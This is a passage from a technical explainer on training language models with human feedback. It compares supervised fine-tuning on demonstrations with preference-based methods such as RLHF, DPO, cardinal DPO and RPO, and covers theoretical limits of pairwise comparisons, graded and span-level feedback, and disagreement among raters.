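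"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also tested whether many more demonstrations could match the benefit of training on comparisons. It describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which cover standard language-processing tasks. The resulting models won 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons, respectively, with the supervised baseline, which had trained on 13,000 prompts. One reason is that the public collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The experiment shows that 13,000 demonstrations of the tasks customers wanted were more useful than a million demonstrations of other tasks, but it did not test the effect of a million demonstrations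 of the tasks customers wanted.

InstructGPT wasn't better in every respect. In a separate test with prompts that often lead to offensive text, raters found the supervised model's continuations the least toxic but also liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model may have avoided offence by writing very short or degenerate text.

### What the comparison stage added besides comparisons

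Both experiments compared a model trained on demonstrations with one trained on demonstrations and a good deal more.

| Resource | Supervised model | Feedback model, in addition or instead |
|---|---|---|
| Human data for Reddit summaries | 123,169 posters' summaries | 64,832 comparisons by trained raters |
| Posts used in reinforcement learning | None | 287,790, with no summaries needed |
| Prompts for InstructGPT | 13,000 with demonstrations | 33,000 with rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning |
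| Computing for the largest InstructGPT, in petaflop/s-days | 4.9 | 60 |

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done by a computer performing a quadrillion operations per second for a day. The feedback models were also trained on their own answers. Each Reddit model generated a million summaries during reinforcement learning and received a score for each one, whereas the supervised model was trained only to continue text that a person had begun.

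The Reddit experiment also changed the standard of quality. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that would inform a reader who couldn't see the post, and they trained raters to apply that standard. These raters supplied the comparisons and judged the final summaries. The supervised model imitated Reddit posters, who didn't know the standard and had a somewhat different aim because they were writing for other Reddit users. SFT on summaries written by the raters might have closed part of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have required raters to spend about as much time writing demonstrations as they spent comparing summaries, but considered this prohibitively expensive.

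InstructGPT largely avoids this problem, because the same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. Ouyang and colleagues also hired people who had produced no training data, and they favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. But the rankings were used in addition to the demonstrations, not in place of them. The 73.4% is therefore good evidence for adding a comparison stage to SFT, but little evidence about whether an hour of comparing is worth more than an hour of writing.

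### Training only on the winners

To isolate the effect of the rejected answers, a developer can discard them and run ordinary SFT on the preferred answers to the same prompts. Any advantage of preference training over this baseline must come from the rejected answers or from the training method.

Such a test needs a measure of success. In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), Zhang and Ranganath prove that the only suitable measure based on preference data alone is a form of win rate, meaning how often people prefer the model's answers to those of some fixed opponent. They require the measure to reflect both what people prefer and how often the model gives each answer. The percentage of stored pairs that a model ranks correctly fails this requirement, because the model may hardly ever write either answer. It could, for example, give answer A five times the probability of answer D and still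 usually give an answer worse than both. The average reward is equivalent to a form of win rate if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but real choices may not.

The four-answer example shows what SFT on winners can achieve. Suppose the original model writes two answers at a time, raters choose between them according to the scores used earlier (2 for A and B, 1 for C, −1 for D), and SFT continues until the new model gives each answer as often as it won. An answer's new probability is then

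2 × (its old probability) × (its chance of beating a random answer from the old model)

The factor of 2 is there because each answer has two chances to appear in a pair. The last column of the table gives the RLHF solution with β = 1, calculated earlier.

| | Original model | SFT on winners | RLHF solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the demonstration) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B (equally good) | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
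| C (too technical) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| D (false) | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Win rate against the original model | 50% | 60% | 68% |

SFT on winners is a clear improvement, but the model still gives the false answer, D, 19% of the time. Of those 19 percentage points, 16 come from pairs in which both answers were D, so D won by default. Discarding pairs of identical answers would reduce D to 5% and raise the win rate to 66%. This fix is harder with real data, where a model can give two false answers in different words. The data record only that one beat the other, so SFT trains on a false answer as if it were a good one.

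SFT on the winner works better with more candidates, since a false answer is less likely to be the best of four than the better of two. In the experiment by Song and colleagues on dividing up a labelling budget, the smaller model scored 1.2 points lower with SFT on the winner than with the loss that used the ranking when each prompt had two answers. With four answers the gap was only 0.2 points, so discarding the three lower-ranked answers made almost no difference. SFT on the winner still relied on comparisons, because somebody had to compare the four answers to find the best one, and that selection gave the model information about quality. The result therefore doesn't show that demonstrations are as good as comparisons.

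A more recent experiment had the opposite result. Ettinger and colleagues used Olmo 3's answer pairs, each with one answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Continuing SFT on the preferred answers lowered scores on all their evaluation tasks, while running DPO on the same answers paired with the worse ones strongly raised scores in mathematics and programming. The researchers suspect that Olmo had nothing left to gain from imitating the preferred answers because they were worse than the demonstrations it had already trained on.

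A variation on the blue sky example shows how this can happen. The model already gives B 60% of the time and C and D 20% each, and C is used as the preferred answer. One SFT step of size one raises C to 47% and cuts B to 35%, while D only falls to 17%. The average score drops from 1.20 to 1.00. One DPO step on the pair "C over D" leaves B at 57% and lowers D to 12%, and the average score rises to 1.34. Imitating a mediocre answer makes a good model worse, but training on a comparison between that answer and a bad one can still improve the model.

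Ettinger and colleagues report these results from one run of each evaluation. No person compared the answers, so the experiment tests the value of the contrast rather than of human judgement.

### When good demonstrations are enough

The strongest evidence for demonstrations comes from work on their quality. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training, and it gave competitive answers to a wide range of prompts. The model was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) reports that the examples came from question-and-answer forums such as Stack Exchange, from wikiHow and Reddit, and from people who wrote some specially. All of them had the style of a helpful assistant.

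*Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* (2024) reaches the usual conclusion that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little instruction data to give good answers. On this view, the pretrained model can already explain why the sky is blue, and SFT mainly teaches it to respond to a question with an explanation. The lack of ranked answers in SFT data would then matter less, because pretraining has already taught the model much about which explanations are sound.

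Two limitations that Zhou and colleagues mention fit the case for comparisons, though. Their model usually answered well, but an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak answer, so training on good demonstrations had not reliably ruled out bad ones. Constructing the examples also took considerable mental effort and would be hard to scale up. The result doesn't show how much comparisons would have improved the same model.

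Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, using language models in place of human writers and raters. Many developers at the time fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then ran preference training on choices made by GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage seemed to help a lot, but it also brought in a better source of information, so Sharma and colleagues asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations as well.

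Using prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, they compared preference training, with SFT on 10% of the prompts and DPO on the other 90%, against SFT on all the prompts. They tried both methods on several pretrained models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 test instructions.

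When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, adding GPT-4's choices raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most of the models. SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every model, and adding GPT-4's choices after that gave little further improvement. The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. Most of the gain from AI feedback therefore came from using a stronger teacher.

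The result is more striking because the set-up favoured preference training. The model that chose the preferred answers also judged the final test, so DPO had trained directly on the judge's preferences. Each DPO pair also included an answer from the teacher, which worked better than the usual practice of pairing two of the model's own samples.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to human feedback, because comparing answers takes people less effort than writing one, while a language model has to read both answers first, which may take more computing than writing a new one. Language models are also often better at producing answers than at judging them. A developer who can get excellent answers cheaply has less need for comparisons, but often no source of such answers exists, for instance when the model in training is already the strongest available.

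This also helps reconcile the study with Olmo 3. GPT-4's answers were far better than anything the models in training would have written, so the models could learn a lot by imitating them. Olmo had already trained on better answers than the ones it was later given to imitate. SFT should help when the demonstrations are better than the model's current answers. Preference training can work even when both answers are worse than the model's own, provided that the difference between them is informative.

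### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

RLHF often produces better results than training directly on the same stored comparisons. Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why, since their proof implies that training a reward model first should not help under ideal conditions.

The proof assumes that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same rankings, and that training finds the best solution in each case. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, supports the same conclusion. Processing data can lose information about its source but never add any, so a reward model's scores cannot contain more information about the raters than their choices did.

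The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and the Pythia family of open models. Offline training ran DPO on the stored comparisons. In online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became a new pair for DPO. Both versions used the same loss, settings and starting model. The online version was clearly better when GPT-4o judged the summaries. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human data.

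Both versions learn from comparisons, so this does not test demonstrations against comparisons. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same puzzle arises with demonstrations, since the linear version of SPIN has the same average gradient as SFT, yet interactive methods often do better in practice. They found evidence that each of the following explanations was at best part of the answer.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that it is not the whole answer |
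|---|---|
| The model's own samples are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons |
| Offline training fails to keep the model close to the reference model | Both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| Additional samples make it easier to find a good model | Online training with nearly three times as many prompts did barely better |
| Reward models can use more varied data | Online training still helped when all the pairs came from the SFT model |
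| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this does not explain |

The remaining explanation, which they favour, is that judging is often simpler to learn than writing. For example, a learner can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it has to know which way to turn at every junction.

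DPO's implicit scores don't allow this shortcut. Each score is a sum over tokens, and the probability of each token depends on everything that might follow it, so the model effectively has to learn to write to get the scores right. In the experiments, a reward model that gave the whole summary a single score predicted held-out choices more accurately than one that summed token probabilities. Adding DPO's reference model to the summed version made its predictions even less accurate. The three reward models ranked in the same order when they were used to pick the best of many summaries.

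The explanation also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases. In the first, the model had to summarise each post in two words, which leaves very little writing to learn, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a person's reference summary appears in the model's summary, in the same order. A judge would need to know the reference summary to apply this score, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online training brought no improvement, even though the model had not yet reached its limit, since another epoch of offline DPO improved it slightly.

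These two results make the explanation more convincing, because the other explanations give no obvious reason for the advantage to disappear in just these cases. Still, the tests cover one kind of task and fairly small models, and the two-word experiment used GPT-4o for both the training labels and the final judgement. The theory also implies that the advantage should vanish with unlimited comparisons, but Swamy and colleagues found that the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they added data from their dataset. They suggest that learning to write good summaries directly would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

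Swamy and colleagues' claim concerns how many examples a network needs, not how much effort people need. Raters may find it easy to choose between two explanations of the sky's colour even if the rule behind their choices is very hard to learn. That ease helps in collecting comparisons, while the advantage Swamy and colleagues propose makes comparisons more useful once collected, but only if training goes through a separate judge. A separate judge could also help with demonstrations, as when Zeng and colleagues got a useful reward model by ranking demonstrations above the model's own answers.

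### Demonstrations and comparisons in recent training

Later studies have not shown either method to be clearly better. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a study of the data used after pretraining, concentrates on SFT partly because preference methods need data in different formats, which makes the methods hard to compare cleanly. It does test whether the choice of demonstrations still matters after preference training. The study compared Llama models fine-tuned on two public collections, Tulu and SmolTalk, and on a new mixture called TuluTalk. TuluTalk gave the best results both after SFT and after all the models had gone through DPO, so preference training did not make up for weaker demonstrations.

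Stiennon and colleagues compared training on human-written summaries with training on human choices between summaries. Olmo 3's later test of SFT against DPO used answers written by models and ranked the larger model's answer higher. Such experiments are cheap enough that researchers can use the same prompts and preferred answers for both methods, which was not possible in the early experiments. But they measure how well one model can learn from others, and a person's choice may contain information that a difference in model size does not.

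Practitioners now tend to treat the methods as doing different jobs. Verma describes SFT as teaching form, preference training as teaching taste, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks as teaching judgement. The division is rough, since LIMA's demonstrations conveyed some taste and Olmo 3's pairs improved mathematics. For the question about the sky, SFT would teach the model to give a short answer addressed to a child, and preference training would teach it whether to favour the plain explanation or the glass of milk. An automatic check could catch the story about the sea only if somebody had written down the correct answer.

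## A comparison gives the order of two answers but not the size of the difference

Suppose a model can solve puzzles in either a brief or a careful style. It can't tell the three puzzles below apart in advance, so it has to use the same style for all of them. The numbers are invented and represent how much each solution is worth to the user.

| Puzzle | Brief style | Careful style | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
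| First | 1 | 0.9 | Brief |
| Second | 1 | 0.9 | Brief |
| Third | 0 | 1 | Careful |
| Total | 2 | 2.8 | Brief, two to one |

The brief and careful styles both solve the first two puzzles, but the careful answers are slightly worse because they are longer. On the third puzzle, the brief answer skips a check and is wrong. The brief style wins two of the three comparisons, even though the careful style has the higher total value.

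Training on these comparisons makes the language model worse. If the reward model also can't distinguish the puzzles, it will score the brief style log 2, or 0.69 points, above the careful one. If the language model starts out using each style half the time, RLHF with β = 1 raises the brief style's share to two thirds, and the expected total falls from 2.4 to 2.27.

A better algorithm couldn't determine which style is better overall, because the comparisons don't record how much better each winning answer was. If the careful solution to the third puzzle were worth only 0.1, the three comparisons would come out the same, but the careful style would total 1.9 and the brief style would be the right choice. The comparisons are enough only if the model can distinguish the third puzzle from the other two, because it can then use the winning style on each puzzle, for a total of 3. The size of a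 preference matters when improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse.

### A limit that more comparisons do not remove

The loss can be far larger than in this example, even with unlimited data. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves this for a simplified picture of training, in which a model acquires a fixed set of strategies in pretraining and later training changes only which strategy it uses for which prompt. The model turns each prompt into an internal representation and picks a strategy based only on that representation. There are far more possible prompts than representations, so many prompts have to share one, as the three puzzles did. This picture draws on evidence that later training mostly reinforces abilities a model already has, such as the finding that reinforcement learning on a single problem can work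 well.

The comparisons in this picture are as good as they could be. A perfectly reliable rater compares any two strategies on any prompt, as often as the developer likes, and computing power is unlimited. Even so, for every pretrained model and every training method that uses only comparisons, there is some way of valuing the answers for which

(average value of the best model within reach) / (average value of the model that training produces) ≥ c × √m

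where m is the number of strategies and c is a constant. A developer who could observe the values themselves, even with noise, would eventually find the best model.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a model has 100 strategies and can't tell prompts apart, and the prompts fall into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite strategy. Whatever the training method does with the comparisons, at least one of the ten favourites gets a probability of 10% or less. Suppose also that this strategy is worth 1 to the group that favours it, that every other strategy is worth almost nothing to that group, and that all strategies are worth about 0.01 to everybody else. These values fit the comparisons perfectly, because tiny differences between them can preserve the original order.

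The trained model then averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. Always using the neglected strategy would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 400 strategies and 20 groups, the ratio is about 11. The full proof extends this result to models that can tell some prompts apart, by showing that there is always some grouping that the model's representations can't separate well.

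The theorem describes a worst case, since the values are chosen to make whatever model the method has produced perform badly. It shows that comparisons can't guarantee a good model, but it doesn't estimate how much a typical training run loses.

### Why reasoning habits are more at risk than instruction following

Zhao and colleagues expect the most harm to strategies that are slightly worse on most prompts and much better on a few. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops to question an earlier step and tries again. When they used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the backtracking of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, on ten problems, it labelled the vast majority as serving no purpose. Ideally, a model would backtrack only after a mistake, but mistakes are hard to recognise, so it needs a general habit of backtracking more or less often. It is therefore in the same position as the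 model with the three puzzles.

Instruction following rarely involves such a trade-off. An answer in the requested format is better than one in the wrong format on nearly every prompt, so counting wins and adding up values lead to the same choice.

Zhao and colleagues studied how raters might treat backtracking by generating solutions to mathematics and reasoning problems and pairing a correct solution that backtracked with a correct one that didn't. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the rater, with either instructions modelled on InstructGPT's or a short request to pick the better answer. On the mathematics problems, it chose the direct solution 78% of the time with the longer instructions and 94% with the short ones. On the reasoning problems, it chose the direct solution 52% of the time with the longer instructions (against 41% for the backtracking one) and 70% with the short ones. Comparing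 only the shortest solutions of each type reduced the gap in mathematics but didn't remove it.

Both solutions in these pairs had to be correct, so the pairs leave out the cases in which backtracking helps most. In the puzzle example, that would mean comparing the styles only on the first two puzzles. The experiment confirms that a rater may dislike unnecessary backtracking, but a real dataset would also contain pairs in which the direct solution is wrong.

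Preference data doesn't always suppress reasoning, either. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) had models write out long reasoning before each response and trained them with reinforcement learning against a reward model based on preferences. Scores on three chat benchmarks rose by 3 to 7 points. A judge that sees only the final response can't penalise backtracking in the reasoning, so a developer may be able to avoid this bias by hiding the reasoning from the judge.

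### When different priorities produce the same comparisons

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) reaches a related conclusion with a much shorter proof. Suppose training can produce only two models, which differ on two prompts. One model avoids a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, and the other writes more elegantly on the second. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about style, so they prefer different models. They would supply identical comparisons, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons must give them both the same model. Therefore, no such algorithm can find the best available model for every possible set of preferences.

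This theorem doesn't measure how much worse the wrong choice is, but it requires no assumptions about strategies or internal representations. It does assume a trade-off between performance on the two prompts. If training could produce a third model that did well on both, both developers would want it, and the comparisons would be enough to identify it.

Whitfill and Slocum checked whether real training involves such trade-offs by tracking DPO's loss on 100 held-out prompts. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. They conclude that DPO does worse on some prompts to do better on others, without any information about which matter more. But overfitting or a few mislabelled pairs could also raise the loss on individual prompts, and we can't distinguish these causes from trade-offs using this measurement.

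Their remedy is to collect cardinal feedback, which says how much better an answer is. They asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, though no money changed hands. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas an answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1. They propose dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, because some raters name larger sums than others. They collected more than 25,000 judgements, and raters reported that naming an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

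They then replaced DPO's loss with

(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − w)²

where w is the stated amount. This "cardinal DPO" stops pushing the two answers apart when the score gap in the model matches w.

In one test, the developer could only choose how to mix two models that differed on three prompts, much like the two styles and three puzzles. Raters judged each prompt separately and also said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%. The order of the answers was usually enough to identify the preferred model, but when it wasn't, the size of the differences was a good guide.

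Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset with each method. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify whether the answers in a pair differed in substance or only in style.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amount raters would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
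| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO got hardly any more pairs right than DPO overall. It did better on the important pairs and worse on those about style, a trade-off that training on the amounts should encourage. The gains were modest, and both models lost to GPT-4 almost every time. In a simulation, Cardinal DPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, a larger gain, but a reward model supplied exact gaps that no human rater could provide.

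### Reading the size of a preference from how often raters agree

Zhao and colleagues' first theorem assumes raters who never make mistakes. Real raters are inconsistent, and their inconsistency carries information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if p is the share of raters who choose one answer over another, the gap between the two scores is

log[p / (1 − p)]

Knowing how often raters choose each answer can be enough to solve the problem with the three puzzles, because a stronger preference produces a larger majority. If the values in the table are Bradley–Terry scores, raters choose the brief style 52% of the time on each of the first two puzzles and 27% on the third. That averages 44%, so a reward model that pools the choices favours the careful style, as it should.

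With more consistent raters, training would favour the brief style again. If every score were 20 times as large, raters would choose that style 88% of the time on the first two puzzles and almost never on the third, so it would win 59% of all choices. A developer with many judgements of each pair could still estimate each gap separately, and the 88% would correctly indicate a gap of 2. But the gap on the third puzzle would be 20, and raters would choose the brief style there only about twice in a billion judgements. Even with a gap of 5, 100 raters would all choose the same answer about half the time. Frequencies are therefore a poor measure of large preferences, which matter most, although they measure small ones well.

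The share of people who prefer an answer also may not reflect how important the difference is. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose accurate health advice over dangerous advice. The two preferences are almost equally common, but the choice of health advice matters more.

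Most datasets contain just one judgement per pair, so developers can't calculate how often people prefer one answer to the other. A neural network partly makes up for this by giving similar answers similar scores, which pools evidence from related pairs. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found through simulations that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models did learn something about the true sizes of the gaps. They also warn that a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code can't establish how a gap between poems relates to a gap between programs.

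Zhao and colleagues accept that earlier work found comparisons sufficient when raters' choices follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula. Their objection is that a developer has to know the exact relation between value and choice in advance and can't verify it from the choices. They prove that comparisons fail again under a slightly different relation, in which a rater chooses between answers worth u₁ and u₂ with probability

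P(y₁ beats y₂) = u₁ / (u₁ + u₂)

The usual formula has exp(r) in place of u, so the two formulas describe the same choices and differ only in whether an answer's value is r or u. If the value is r, the choices leave an unknown constant for each prompt, which is harmless because it adds the same amount to every answer. If the value is u, they leave an unknown multiplier for each prompt. Answers worth 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt, and 0.009 and 0.001 on another, both produce a 90% preference, although the choice on the first prompt matters a hundred times as much.

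For this case, the lower bound on the loss grows in proportion to m, not √m. The bound is worse despite the choices containing more information because this theorem lets some prompts matter far more than others, while the earlier one holds even when the values of all strategies add up to one on every prompt.

### Ratings and graded preferences

A developer can ask about the size of a preference without asking for an exact number. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. On the three puzzles, that would leave only one win, for the careful style. But this works only where a coarse idea of success is good enough. Zhao and colleagues also cite a result from voting theory that a small number of cardinal judgements, growing with the square of log m, is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor.

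Graded preferences, which label a preference as strong or weak, are a compromise between a plain comparison and an exact value. According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), these labels are often easier to give than exact values, and many datasets already include them. Rating each answer separately can also take less effort than comparing two. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a few ratings quickly establish roughly how good an answer is but are inefficient for ordering answers of similar quality.

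*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested ratings and comparisons on the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The comparisons captured some differences that the ratings missed, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

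Annotators often disagreed about how strongly they preferred one answer. Agreement between their graded preferences was 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropping pairs with widely spread judgements or no clear winner. Some of that increase is automatic because the procedure removes disagreement. The procedure also requires three to five annotators per pair.

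The researchers then compared two ways of using the strength m, coded as 1, 2 or 3. The margin loss subtracts it from the score gap, and the scaled loss multiplies the usual loss by it:

margin loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model already scores the preferred answer two points higher, and annotators called it much better, so m is 3. The ordinary loss is 0.13, the scaled loss 0.38 and the margin loss 1.31. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the record three times, while the margin loss pushes strongly to widen the gap until it is well above three points.

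| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7% |

Comparisons matched ratings only when the loss made good use of the strength labels, and combining comparisons with ratings worked better than using either alone. The strength labels barely improved the language model itself. With DPO, the model trained on the scaled loss scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, and the one trained on the ordinary loss scored 52.8.

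*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises margins and scaling as improvised additions that don't model how people choose between "slightly better" and "much better". It instead uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. This predicts the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time, though an error of one level can still mean confusing a slight preference with a clear one.

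To avoid asking raters how strong their preferences are, Kaufmann and colleagues rank comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. They then train the reward model so that the gaps between its scores for the two answers follow the same order. They tested three sources for the ranking on a dataset with four judgements per comparison. Agreement among the raters worked best, improving accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 3.0 points, but it required all four judgements. Raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

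Response time would take no extra effort to collect, and quick choices often indicate strong preferences, but it performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because the raters were also filling in justifications and other labels while being timed.

### Letting a reward model supply the gap

Once a reward model has learned from ratings, it can estimate the gap between the answers in any new pair. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a training method that uses these estimates, called reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). NVIDIA had noticed that some rejected answers were only slightly worse than the chosen ones and others far worse, but DPO trained the model to push every pair as far apart as possible. As a result, the model "unlearned" good answers that had narrowly lost.

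RPO compares two gaps. One, a, is the gap implied by the model's probabilities, as in DPO. The other, b, comes from the reward model. The loss is

σ(b) log[σ(b) / σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) log[(1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))]

which is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise. In the blue sky example, A scores one point more than C. With β = 1, RPO stops when A has become about 2.7 times as likely relative to C as it was in the reference model. If a judge happened to choose A over the equally good B, DPO would push B down, but RPO would see a gap of zero and leave their ratio alone.

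After DPO, NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO. In a test of instruction following, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 61.7% to 79.9%. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 88.5% to 92.3%. But RPO also used more data than DPO (300,000 examples instead of 160,000), and NVIDIA reports no matching run with further rounds of DPO, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using the size of the gap between answers.

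The method requires little human effort because the reward model needed only about 10,000 human-annotated examples. But any mistakes the reward model learned from them affect the target gap for every pair it scores.

### Feedback on parts of an answer

Raters can also say what is wrong with an answer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long answers and ticked their reasons. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version became the preferred answer in a pair with the version before it, so 277 annotated answers yielded 1,303 pairs.

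Highlighting added little work because most of the effort went into reading. Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers with highlighting, compared with 419 seconds for a plain comparison. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47 on a scale similar to Wang and colleagues') but hardly at all on the exact passages to highlight. The researchers don't consider the disagreement over passages a serious problem, since one annotator may not have marked a fault that another did.

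Human judges compared the resulting models on 40 prompts. The model trained on stepwise rewrites had an Elo rating of 1634, and the one trained on ordinary comparisons had 1465. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the first model would win about 73% of the time. Training on only the first and last versions of each answer gave 1612, so the intermediate steps added little. Fine-tuning on the final rewrites alone gave 1377, about the same as the original model's 1383, which suggests that the contrast with the worse version mattered.

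Highlights show where an answer fails and often why, but not how much the failure matters. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how much each rewrite improves an answer, or even be sure that every rewrite improves it. In the blue sky example, an annotator could mark a clumsy phrase in A and the claim about the sea in D. Each mark would produce one pair, and both pairs would have the same weight. Pairing such similar answers can also be risky, and some of CH-Wang and colleagues' DPO runs on stepwise rewrites broke down completely.

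Written criticism can convey both the fault and its importance. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of a summary, had a model revise the summary to address it, and fine-tuned on the revisions. A reward model trained on comparisons then picked the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned model, and these beat high-quality human summaries about 50.8% of the time. Combining the two kinds of feedback worked better than using either alone. Asking for the most important shortcoming ranks the faults within one summary, but it doesn't show whether one summary's worst fault matters more than another's.

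## What happens to comparisons when people disagree

If ten people compare the plain explanation of the blue sky with the one about milk and a torch, they probably won't all choose the same one. One may have misread an answer, and another may like experiments, but anonymous choices don't show which reason was behind them. As a dataset grows, mistakes mostly average out, but differences in taste remain. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the sources of disagreement between annotators, similarly distinguishes random from systematic variation and treats only the systematic kind as something a model can learn.

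### How often raters agree

When Stiennon and colleagues checked their raters' choices between Reddit summaries, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Given these margins of error, the raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

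Some of the disagreement was probably error. Taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and the researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. But discussion can change people's minds about what matters as well as correct their mistakes. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't improve the reward model, so their choices weren't just noise.

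These rates also come from people who had learned a common standard. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough and dismissed the weakest. OpenAI did much the same for InstructGPT. Its roughly 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, following instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. The "human preferences" in InstructGPT are therefore the preferences of a small group of people paid to follow those instructions.

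### Why people choose differently

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied what annotators disagree about, using two existing datasets with several judgements per pair of answers. They counted a pair as divisive if annotators chose different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divisive. They then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

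| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

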